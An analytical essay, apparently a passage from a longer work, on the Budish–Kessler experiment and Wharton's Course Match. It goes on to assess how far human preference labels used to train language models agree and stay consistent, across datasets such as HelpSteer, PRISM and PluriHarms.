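When students chose directly between the two schedules, 56 preferred the one from A-CEEI and 42 preferred the other. If students were equally likely to prefer either schedule, a lead at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time (one-sided p = 0.094). According to the preferences students had reported, A-CEEI's schedule was better for 79 of them and worse for 35, a lead very unlikely to occur by chance (p < 0.001). The difference between the two measures was also highly significant. Reporting errors had eliminated much of the advantage that A-CEEI appeared to have in the reports.

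Results based on the reports probably overstate what A-CEEI would achieve with perfect reporting, though. Suppose a student types 90 for a course that is worth 60 to her. The computer is more likely to buy her that course, and anyone who scores the schedule by her report will credit A-CEEI with 30 points too many. The same error is less likely to inflate the score of her auction schedule, because she bid for that schedule separately. Budish and Kessler treat the report-based results as an upper bound on the benefits of A-CEEI.

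The same caution applies to their calculation of how many seats students could have traded to mutual advantage. Based on students' reported preferences, such trades could have involved 31.7% of seats after the auction and 5.6% after A-CEEI.

The evidence on envy is stronger. Based on students' direct choices between schedules, 40 students envied fewer schedules under A-CEEI and 23 envied fewer under the auction (one-sided p = 0.022). When the researchers ignored slight preferences, the gap widened, with 36 students envying fewer under A-CEEI and 14 under the auction (p = 0.001). This suggests that careless answers about near-ties didn't produce A-CEEI's advantage.

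A-CEEI again looked better in the reports than in the choices, with 35 students against 4. By their reports, 93 students envied nobody under either mechanism, compared with 65 by direct choice. A software bug lost the data for six of those 65. At least 28 students therefore envied nobody according to their reports but picked someone else's schedule when they saw it. Some of these choices may have been mistakes, since each student had up to 12 chances to make one.

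Budish and Kessler also counted each session as a single vote, decided by the majority of its students. A-CEEI won six sessions on preferred schedules and tied two (p = 0.016). On envy it won five, lost one and tied two (p = 0.109). The six wins on preferred schedules come from the same answers as the 56 to 42 result and ignore the size of each majority, so they are less decisive than they sound. Budish and Kessler also tried two other ways of defining the winners, both using the students' stated strength of preference. Under either one, the score was five to one, which was no longer significant.

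The students themselves didn't notice much improvement. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant the two systems were equal and higher numbers favoured A-CEEI, they averaged 3.90 when asked which system had given them the better schedule and 4.06 when asked which they preferred. If A-CEEI did improve schedules in the laboratory, the benefit was probably modest.

### How reliable are the direct choices?

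All of these results treat a student's direct choice as her true preference. The only check on this was a comparison that students answered twice, and 17 of 115 changed their answer.

A simple calculation shows what this might mean. Suppose that every student really prefers one of the schedules, and that each of her answers is right with probability q, independently of the other. The two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happened for 98 of the 115 students:

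q² + (1 − q)² = 98/115 ≈ 0.85

The solution is q ≈ 0.92, so each answer would be right about 92% of the time. If errors in the reports were independent of errors in the choices, the reports' own accuracy, a, would follow from the 84.4% of comparisons in which the two matched:

0.92a + 0.08(1 − a) = 0.844

This gives a ≈ 0.91, so on these assumptions the reports ranked about 91% of the pairs correctly, and nearly half of the apparent errors were mistakes in the benchmark used to check the reports.

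These numbers are only illustrative. Some of the 17 may have been indifferent, with no way to say so, and made no error. But students may also have remembered their first answer, which would make them look more reliable than they were. The repeated question covered only one kind of pair. Most importantly, a student who has the wrong idea about a course will make the same mistake in her report and in her choice, so the two will agree and the comparison will count as accurate.

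Random answers would make the two mechanisms look more alike. If the 17 inconsistent students were guessing, about as many of the consistent students probably were too, and those would have split about evenly between A-CEEI and the auction. Excluding them would raise A-CEEI's share from 57% to about 59%.

### Missing incentives and other objections

Wharton's administration refused to let Budish and Kessler give some students the schedules those students had built or chosen, so the students' answers had no consequences for them. Two students in each session won $250, but the winners were picked at random. A field experiment that randomly assigned real students to different systems was also not possible.

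Their main reply is that lack of effort would count against A-CEEI. Random answers pull every comparison towards a tie, and a student making little effort would probably do worse with a new form than with an auction she had used before. This is a good defence of the finding that A-CEEI won, but it gives less support to the 84% as an estimate of accuracy in real use, because students with real courses at stake might take more care over both their reports and their choices. They would also have much longer than ten minutes, but many more courses to value.

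Another worry is that students who disliked the auction wanted it to lose. The invitation didn't mention course allocation, although it did mention "pending changes in the MBA program". In an earlier survey, the second-year students who took part had rated the auction's effectiveness at 4.69 out of 7, almost exactly their year's average, so they were no more hostile to it than their classmates. But the whole year may have hoped for a new system, and students could probably recognise the two schedules they had just built. Budish and Kessler accept that they can't rule out sabotage.

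They also used one-sided tests, which check only whether A-CEEI did better and so give p-values half as large as two-sided tests would. They justify this by saying that theory predicted the direction. If the auction had won, they would have concluded that the form needed work, not that the auction was the better mechanism. This is reasonable, and they acknowledge that the 56 to 42 result would be insignificant in a two-sided test. Its p-value would be about 0.19. But under either test, that result is only weak evidence that A-CEEI improved schedules. The envy result remains significant at the 5% level with a two-sided test.

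Budish also has a personal interest in A-CEEI. He invented it, and Budish and colleagues disclose in their 2023 paper that he and his co-author Abraham Othman are founding directors of Cognomos, which sells a course-allocation product based on it. This makes independent replication more valuable, though it is not evidence of bias in the experiment, and the experimenters published the unfavourable survey answers along with the rest.

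### Wharton adopts the mechanism

Wharton decided to adopt A-CEEI in spring 2012 and introduced it in autumn 2013 under the name Course Match. Course Match had to handle about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses a term, far more than the laboratory version. It also had to comply with fire codes, so Budish and colleagues added two stages to the calculation to keep courses within their capacity.

The school kept the same form for reporting preferences but used the experiment to decide where students needed help. It trained them extensively, especially on cardinal values. It also let them see many more than their ten best schedules. This matters because a student who likes mostly popular courses may not be able to afford any of her top ten and will then get a schedule from further down the list.

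Wharton also tried to help students understand A-CEEI. In the laboratory, students had rated their understanding of A-CEEI at 4.83 out of 7, compared with 5.92 for the auction, and some had complained that A-CEEI was a black box. Administrators gave presentations on how it worked and began showing students the final prices so they could see why they had not gotten a course.

The annual student survey included the same questions in 2013, the last year of the auction, and 2014, the first year of Course Match. The share of students satisfied with their schedule rose from 45% to 64%. The share who thought the system allocated classes fairly rose from 28% to 65%, and the share who called it effective or very effective rose from 24% to 53%.

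Popular courses were also spread more evenly under Course Match. In the last autumn of the auction, 32% of students got none of the 20 most popular courses and 5% got three or more. In the first autumn of Course Match, those figures were 13% and zero. The Gini index of the cost of students' schedules, which is zero when every schedule costs the same, fell from 0.54 to 0.32, measured at each system's own prices. A fall was to be expected, since A-CEEI gives students nearly equal budgets.

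The new mechanism may not explain all of these large improvements. Wharton introduced the training, the presentations and the price display at the same time, and some students answered only one of the two surveys. Those who rated the auction in 2013 may also have known that the school was about to abolish it.

The surveys don't show how accurately students reported their preferences to Course Match. Budish and Kessler wanted to survey the whole school about students' true preferences during the auction's last year, so they could calculate what A-CEEI would have given the same students. The administration declined because it thought the survey would confuse people. Outsiders can't easily study the question either. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (2025) criticises Course Match for the work it demands of students, and reports finding neither a public version of the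 software nor large-scale data on its performance.

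## How often labellers agree on which model answer is better

To check a labeller's choices, researchers usually give two people the same pair of model answers and count how often both pick the same one. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 60% agreement is only 10 percentage points above chance.

### Agreement rates in early projects

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. Their labellers picked the better of two summaries of the same post. The researchers gave the labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and fired the lowest performers.

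OpenAI's labelling task for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, was much broader. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt and tried to infer what the prompt's writer wanted. They had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful answers. A second group, who produced no training data, took no such test.

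In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's crowd workers chatted with a model and chose one of two answers at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest answer in ordinary conversations, and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them mainly for the quality of their conversations, not their judgments.

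| Task | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (2020) | Labellers with each other | 72% |
| | Labellers with researchers | 77% |
| | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Answers to instructions (2022) | Screened labellers with each other | 72.6% |
| | Unscreened labellers with each other | 77.3% |
| Open-ended chat (2022) | Crowd workers with researchers | about 63% |

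In the summary task, researchers disagreed with each other about as often as the labellers they hired did, even though the researchers had defined the task. The 77% and 73% figures come from a subset of comparisons and have margins of error of two and four points, respectively. Across the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. Agreement varied more with difficulty and skill, from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

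Labellers who were screened for InstructGPT agreed with each other less often than unscreened labellers did. The screening was meant to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and such people may not agree with each other more often, so the lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean the screening failed.

The crowd workers' 63% comes from 320 comparisons. The comparisons exclude any pair on which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, so the workers' own near-ties can't explain the low figure. Lack of checking might explain some of it, since the researchers didn't expect workers to check facts, and workers often preferred answers with broken web links.

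Later figures are similar. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, collected four people's judgments on each pair of answers and found average agreement of 67.0%. Agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. The labellers spent about three minutes on each judgment, so haste is probably not the main reason they disagreed.

Few published studies seem to compare ordinary labellers directly with subject experts. The researchers in these projects knew what they wanted from the model, but they were not necessarily experts in medicine or law.

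### What agreement implies about accuracy

The calculation for the Wharton students who answered the same question twice also works for two labellers who answer it once each. Suppose one of the two answers is right, every labeller picks it with probability p, and their errors are independent. If labellers do better than chance, an agreement rate of a implies:

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 73% therefore implies accuracy of about 84%, and 63% implies about 75%. Accuracy is higher than agreement because one person's mistake is enough to make two people disagree.

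The 75% figure assumes that Anthropic's researchers made as many mistakes as its crowd workers. If workers are right with probability p and researchers with probability q, the formula becomes:

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Workers who agree with researchers 63% of the time are right 63% of the time if the researchers are always right, and about 66% of the time if the researchers are right 90% of the time.

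If labellers' errors are independent, a developer can reduce them by taking a majority vote. When three labellers are each right 75% of the time, all three are right in 42% of cases and exactly two are right in another 42%. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time.

When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority judgment of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The simple model predicts almost the same gain. If labellers and researchers are equally accurate, 72% agreement implies that each is right 83% of the time. A majority of three such labellers would be right 92% of the time and would agree with a researcher 78% of the time. The team still usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

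Any of the assumptions could be false despite the good fit, and the formula could then make labellers look better or worse than they are.

**Some pairs are harder than others.** Suppose every labeller knows the better answer for the same half of the pairs and guesses on the other half. Labellers are then right 75% of the time overall. Any two of them also agree 75% of the time, on every easy pair and half of the hard ones. The formula turns this into an accuracy of 85%, which is ten points too high. A majority vote wouldn't improve accuracy, because three people guessing are no more accurate than one.

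**Labellers make the same mistakes.** If they share a bias towards long answers, for example, they will agree more often without being more accurate.

**People want different things.** Suppose 80% of labellers prefer a short answer, 20% prefer a long one, and all report their preferences correctly. Two random labellers agree 68% of the time, so the formula gives an accuracy of 80%, although nobody has made a mistake. A majority of three chooses the short answer 90% of the time, so voting makes the labels more consistent by removing most of the minority's preferences.

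This last case could also explain the improvement in the summary task. A majority of three predicts a researcher's choice better than one labeller does, whether the outvoted labeller clicked carelessly or has less common tastes.

### Agreement in recent datasets

Reported agreement is much higher for some recent datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes over 40,000 comparisons that Nvidia collected from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better. The science questions went to people with relevant degrees, and the coding questions to people who had worked as software engineers.

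The paper reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Cohen's kappa is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. The weighted version penalises large differences between ratings more than small ones.

However, Wang and colleagues calculated this figure after removing much of the disagreement. For each pair, they kept only the three judgments that were closest together. They dropped pairs where those three still differed by more than two points, and pairs where someone had said that neither answer was valid.

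The two-point rule could never remove a pair that five people judged, even if they all answered at random. The scale runs from −3 to 3 with no zero, so at least three of the five judgments must favour the same answer, and judgments on the same side are never more than two points apart. The 0.89 shows that the published labels are consistent with each other, but it is little evidence of how often the labellers agreed.

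Agreement is much lower in unfiltered labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the original judgments for two datasets and found a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues give 0.878 for a filtered version of HelpSteer2. Filtering probably explains much of the gap, though the two HelpSteer2 figures aren't strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues worked out preferences from separate scores for each answer, while the filtered version used direct comparisons.

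How strongly labellers say they prefer an answer may also depend on who manages them. In HelpSteer3, labellers from one vendor mostly said that one answer was clearly better, while those from another hedged more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its labellers to give stronger judgments, although the second vendor's prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers. A developer who uses these ratings of preference strength may partly be measuring the vendor's training.

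For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had fewer than 20 trained annotators verify a set of preferences with help from search engines and language models. The team then relabelled the same pairs by other methods and compared the results with the verified labels. People without language-model tools matched the verified label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models alone matched it on 75% and 63%. The team's full method, which showed language models how people had labelled similar pairs, matched it on 93% and 84%.

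The accuracy formula suits the objective pairs best, because they are the most likely to have one right answer. If the verified labels are right 95% of the time, 81% agreement implies that people without language-model tools are right about 84% of the time. Many of their mistakes may come from lack of knowledge. The team notes that annotators aren't experts in every kind of maths and coding problem, and that language models with tools are often more reliable on these problems.

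The comparison between methods is less fair because the people who verified the labels used language models, which favours methods that also use them. The team also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and threw out those on which an annotator couldn't decide, so agreement would probably be lower on a random sample of pairs.

### Why labellers disagree

Writers on RLHF often treat disagreement as error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists "label noise" and "preference ambiguity" as separate problems, but it says label noise arises when annotators "make mistakes or disagree". This definition would count disagreement as noise even when people disagree because they want different answers.

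Zhang and colleagues tried to find out why labellers disagreed. They looked for pairs on which labellers preferred different answers, leaving out those on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The remaining pairs made up 39% of MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and 24% of HelpSteer2, where three to five did. The researchers drew up a list of ten causes, and three of them then used it to classify 50 new examples from each dataset, sometimes assigning several causes to one example.

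Length was the most common cause of disagreement, in 38% of the MultiPref examples and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. When someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, for instance, one answer had 356 words and the other 53. Formatting came up in 20% and 32% of examples, and matters of taste in creative writing in 14% and 22%. Vague prompts accounted for 20% and 22%. For example, when someone asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one answer described the server and the other imitated its command line, which are both reasonable readings of the request.

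In MultiPref, 20% of disagreements were about which of two refusals was better. Factual errors and other defects in the answers played a part in 14% of the MultiPref examples and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and not from labellers' errors. This is plausible for the necklace question, but their method shows only that most disagreements could reflect taste, not how many do. They inferred the causes from the prompts and answers, which can't show whether a labeller clicked carelessly. If someone hit the wrong button on the necklace question, it would look like a disagreement about length. The classification was also partly a matter of judgment, since the three authors' agreement on the causes had a kappa of only about 0.6.

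The summary task provides some evidence on the other side. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other between 65% and 80% of the time, depending on the difficulty of the pair, but about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Discussion doesn't usually change someone's taste for short answers, so many of the original disagreements may have happened because someone missed or misread something. Some of the researchers may also have given way to their colleagues. They were all trying to apply the same standard, which left less room for differences of taste than there would be among people judging chatbot answers.

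The question labellers are asked can also cause disagreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 61.65% agreement when crowd workers gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Some of the workers who disagreed overall may have seen the same strengths and weaknesses in the answers but weighed them differently. A developer can partly fix this by asking about helpfulness and safety separately. The Wharton form had a similar problem, because it couldn't express some preferences.

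Comparing two videos can be harder than judging one at a time. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) asked five people to judge AI-generated videos. Raw agreement was 55% when they compared two videos and 77% when they passed or failed a single one. Most of that gap is due to chance, since the kappas imply that chance alone would produce about 30% agreement on the comparisons and 55% on the pass-or-fail question. After correcting for chance, agreement was still higher on the pass-or-fail question, with a kappa of 0.49 compared with 0.35 for the comparisons. However, if two videos both pass, those judgments don't show which is better.

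### Estimated noise rates

Some papers estimate how many labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a noise rate of 38.97% for Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. If that many labels were mistakes, about 61% would be correct, only 11 percentage points more than with coin tosses.

The estimate comes from Cleanlab, a program that looks for mislabelled examples. It compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on similar data, and flags labels that differ from a confident prediction. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples, or 38.97%. Pan and colleagues say only that the flagged samples "potentially contain noisy preferences".

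This method can't separate error from disagreement. If 80% of labellers prefer short answers, a model will learn to predict that short answers win, and the honest choices of the other 20% will look like mistakes. Pan and colleagues define noise as any departure from a single true preference, so when two people prefer different answers, one of them counts as wrong even if both report accurately. The data can't be used to distinguish error from disagreement either, because normally only one worker judged each comparison.

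The estimate may also count labels as noisy when nobody disagreed about them. Pan and colleagues analysed roughly twice as many samples as the approximately 162,000 comparisons listed in Anthropic's paper, and their method scores answers one at a time, so they probably split each comparison into a "good" answer and a "bad" one. But a poor answer can win a comparison if the other one is worse, and the method may then treat its "good" label as an error.

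Suppose, for example, that the quality of answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and labellers always pick the better of two random answers. In a quarter of pairs, both answers are below 0.5, so a below-average answer is labelled "good", and in another quarter, both are above 0.5, so an above-average answer is labelled "bad". A judge who knew the exact quality of every answer, and called those above 0.5 good, would reject a quarter of all labels even though none of them is a mistake. Cleanlab flags only confident contradictions, so it would reject fewer, but it would still flag some correct labels as errors.

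The other estimates in the paper fit this explanation. The estimated noise is between 1.44% and 6.09% for three datasets that score each answer separately. It is much higher for the two that record preferences between answers, at 38.97% for Anthropic's and 47.77% for one from online forums. Better labelling may account for part of the difference, since at least two people reviewed every annotation in *HelpSteer* (2023), one of the low-noise datasets. But the gap is so large that the format of the labels is probably a major cause.

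The agreement figures also suggest that an error rate of 38.97% is too high. If crowd workers agreed with researchers 63% of the time, and the two groups' errors were independent, the workers were wrong at most 37% of the time. The rate would reach 37% only if the researchers were never wrong. If the two groups were equally accurate, the workers were wrong about 25% of the time. The true error rate would be even lower if some workers simply wanted different answers from the researchers. The 63% comes from only 320 comparisons, so it could be off by about five points.

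## When the same labeller judges the same thing twice

Two labellers may disagree because they want different answers. Taste is a less likely explanation when one labeller contradicts herself, so researchers sometimes ask people to judge the same thing again. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such repeats in two existing datasets and concluded that many labels don't record a stable preference.

### Answers without a preference behind them

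One proposal sorts labels into four types. A non-attitude comes from a labeller who had no view to report, so developers should discard it or give it little weight. A constructed preference is formed on the spot but still contains some information. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or in how the labeller did it, such as misreading the scale. The fourth type is a genuine preference, which may still be unsettled.

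The idea of non-attitudes comes from Converse's work on political surveys, and the idea of constructed preferences comes from experiments on choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971 that people could choose one gamble over another yet put a higher value on the one they had rejected. A person with a fixed ranking should favour the same gamble whether choosing between the two or valuing them. Slovic later argued that people often have no complete ranking to consult and build their preferences when someone asks.

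Ghafouri and colleagues accept that changeable answers can still be useful. If a labeller picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. But the same 75% isn't evidence of a weak preference if the labeller has no view, or if her choice depends on the wording or on which answer appears first. A reward model fitted to the choices comes out the same in each case.

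### Identical answers with different scores

The first dataset, PRISM, comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) and contains 8,011 conversations between people around the world and 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the highest-scoring one gave two answers at every later turn. People scored each answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them.

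Ghafouri and colleagues report 683 pairs of very similar items in which the same person scored both items. In 136 of the pairs (19.9%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. Nearly all of the 136 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the rest, the person may have thought one answer was better.

The researchers then narrowed the 65 cases to the 44 in which the answers also came from the same model. In one of these, someone wrote "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the same person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed preferences, the labeller gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because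 it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another.

These cases can't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers selected all 44 because the scores differed, and they don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores. The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the inconsistent cases, not of all labels.

The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' view of what people could care about. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. They then cite the strong link between content and classification as evidence for their taxonomy, but this reasoning is partly circular. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those was classified as a non-attitude, so the cases give little support to the claim that these failures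 are common in the value judgments that matter most for alignment.

Some of the repeats may not have been on separate occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two answers from the same model, and short replies could easily be identical. In one of the 44 cases, the model said it was happy to have given tips on "better investing your money", and the person scored this reply 100 and 50. It seems unlikely that the same exchange took place in two separate conversations. If the two copies appeared side by side, the person may have thought the task required a winner, in which case the different scores would reflect a fault in the task rather than a change of mind.

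### Reconciling 20% with 56%

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM labeller gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs, although the rate for all 683 pairs was only 20%. The two figures probably come from different sets of pairs. In a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold, the researchers counted 43,933 pairs, and the scores in 24,138 of them (54.9%) were at least 15 points apart. Both figures could still be true of the same pairs if a few very consistent people supplied most of them.

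The reported average gap between scores, 23.7 points across all candidate pairs, also fits the larger set better. If only 136 of 683 pairs were at least 15 points apart, those 136 would need an average gap of about 60 points to produce that figure, but the 44 classified cases had an average gap of 35.

The larger set may be of little use for measuring consistency. Four answers to one opening prompt make six pairs with identical prompts, so 8,011 conversations could produce about 48,000 such pairs. If most of the 43,933 pairs arose this way, the 55% measures how often people thought one model's answer was clearly better than another's, which is what Kirk and colleagues asked them to judge.

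### Similar prompts with different harm ratings

The second dataset contains ratings of prompts, not answers. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The researchers chose prompts from across the whole range but favoured borderline ones.

Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings and found seven pairs. This gave them 673 cases in which one person had rated both prompts in a pair. In 240 of these (35.7%), the ratings were at least 15 points apart.

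However, only three of the seven pairs made equivalent requests. In each of the other four, the researchers themselves thought that one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. Their detailed results show what the 240 cases contain:

| How the two ratings differed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Equivalent prompts, more than 30 points apart | 47 |
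| Equivalent prompts, over 15 and up to 30 points apart | 35 |
| More harmful prompt rated lower by more than 15 points | 31 |
| More harmful prompt rated higher by more than 15 points | 106 |
| Exactly 15 points apart (the remainder) | 21 |

People in the largest group distinguished between the prompts as the researchers thought they should. Excluding that group and the 21 cases on the threshold leaves 113 cases, or 17% of the 673.

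The equivalent pairs provide the best evidence. The two ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of the 281 cases. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help running a nuclear reactor unsafely. Gaps this large were much rarer when both prompts were plainly harmless, appearing in 5% of cases for two questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied.

Some of these errors would remain after averaging across people. The average rating was 79.6 for one reactor prompt and 64.7 for the other, so the wording seems to have shifted people's ratings in the same direction. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but those errors mostly cancelled out, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3.

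The reactor ratings are errors only if the prompts are equivalent, and a single researcher made that judgment. One prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, so a labeller who knows little about reactors could reasonably find the first more worrying. Ghafouri and colleagues also tried two pairs of reworded prompts on 15 new people, two of whom (about 13%) gave ratings at least 15 points apart.

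### Dropping the inconsistent labellers

Ghafouri and colleagues say that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out inconsistent labellers flips the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. To measure inconsistency here, they group prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divide the variation in a person's ratings within each theme by the variation they would expect in a random set of that person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent.

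This ratio measures how widely a person's ratings spread across different prompts, not how much their repeated judgments of the same prompt differ. The prompts in PluriHarms vary in harmfulness by design, so someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones may look inconsistent.

The ratio can also make lenient people look less consistent than strict ones. Suppose that 30% of all prompts are mild, 50% borderline and 20% severe, while one theme has 10% mild, 50% borderline and 40% severe. A strict labeller always gives 100 to borderline and severe prompts and 0 to mild ones. A lenient labeller always gives 100 to severe prompts and 0 to the rest. Both apply their rule perfectly. If a labeller gives 100 to a share p of prompts and 0 to the others, the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), so the ratios are:

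Strict: (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

Lenient: (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 1.5

The researchers found that more "inconsistent" people tended to give lower harm ratings (r = −0.65). They interpret this as evidence that unstable judgments lean towards permissiveness. At least some of the correlation may come from the way they calculate the ratio.

The 18.6% seems to combine two results. The researchers simulated majority votes among five labellers drawn from everyone, from the more consistent half, or from the less consistent half. Compared with drawing from everyone, dropping the less consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and dropping the more consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%. With so many borderline prompts and only five voters, some verdicts might change even if the researchers dropped half of the labellers at random.

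The two halves' average ratings differ by 13 points, so filtering out one half would shift the overall average by only about half that, not by the full 13 points they report. They didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

### Inattention and other explanations

Inattention is the simplest rival explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and type of content. Occasional lapses are still possible, since someone can pass a check and then rush through the last of 150 prompts. Attention may also vary with content, because people have little reason to concentrate on a greeting.

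Another objection is that a better statistical model could estimate how noisy each labeller and each item is. The researchers accept that such models exist but argue that different failures need different remedies. This is a good reply because no extra parameter can recover a preference that the labeller never had. They also argue that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness, but this argument is weaker because it relies on the ratio.

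Random errors average out over many labels, but the gap between the reactor prompts suggests that some effects of wording don't. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items as a check in a job of 10,000 labels would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest leaving at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat so that people can't recall their first answer. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect the finished models.

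### Repeating a pairwise choice

PRISM and PluriHarms contain numerical scores, while reward models usually learn from pairwise choices. A labeller might score two answers 80 and 60 one day, then 65 and 45 the next. Both scores fall by 15 points, but she prefers the same answer each time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people repeat their pairwise choices. For questions they had once asked ChatGPT, participants compared an answer that used personal information about them with one that didn't. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons between them without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

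These figures are low for such favourable conditions. The participants were judging answers to their own questions, and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially. However, the scale included "about the same", so some people may have moved to a tie without reversing their preference. With only ten people, the 68% could easily be off by ten points or more. The Wharton students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but they saw the pair again within one session.

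If people repeat their own choices only 68% of the time, two people with identical tastes would also agree only about 68% of the time. Agreement between different labellers is often close to that. Some of their disagreement may therefore come from each labeller's own inconsistency, although the tasks are too different for a precise comparison.

A repeat should also reverse the order of the answers. A labeller who always picks the answer on the left would look consistent if the order stayed the same, but would contradict herself every time if it was reversed. People can have strong habits of this kind without noticing. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason. Developers can turn such a habit into random error by shuffling the answers,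 but they still learn nothing about quality from those choices.

Few studies seem to have asked people to repeat a preference between model answers with the order reversed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a similar test in which people rated how alike two answers were on a five-point scale. When people repeated ratings after a substantial delay with the order reversed, every new rating was within one point of the original. Random ratings would be that close only about half the time. Yet different people agreed only modestly on overall similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each person seems to have applied a fairly steady standard that others didn't share. These were judgments of similarity, so they don't show that preferences would be equally steady.

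### Swapping the choice in secret

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether labellers notice when someone else changes their choice. The method comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and researchers secretly handed them the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time.

Wu gave 50 people 20 pairs of answers each from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and asked them to choose between the answers in each pair. On half of the trials, they then saw a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain their choice. On four of these trials per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

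People objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. In one case, someone chose an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, the morning star. The next page swapped in the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% probably overstates how many people failed to notice. Wu counted a detection only if someone wrote in their explanation that the answer shown wasn't the one they had chosen, and the page didn't ask whether it was. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected at the time but described the manipulation afterwards. Some explanations also fitted the original choice better than the answer on the screen, so these participants may have remembered what they liked without realising that the page showed a different answer.

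The experiment is better evidence about explanations than about the reliability of labels. A developer who asks labellers to justify their choices can't assume that a fluent justification reflects a real preference. But the experiment doesn't show that 91% of labels are unreliable, because in ordinary labelling the computer records the first click and nobody swaps it. Wu also didn't ask people to choose again, so the results don't show how often their preferences would have changed. Participants matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close calls or that people made little effort.

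### Are choices steadier than scores?

Choices are probably steadier than ratings, because they don't require the labeller to use a scale the same way each time. The Wharton students were also much better at ranking courses than at putting numbers on them. Kirk and colleagues used a slider to capture how strongly people felt, but they acknowledge that it adds noise because it takes more thought.

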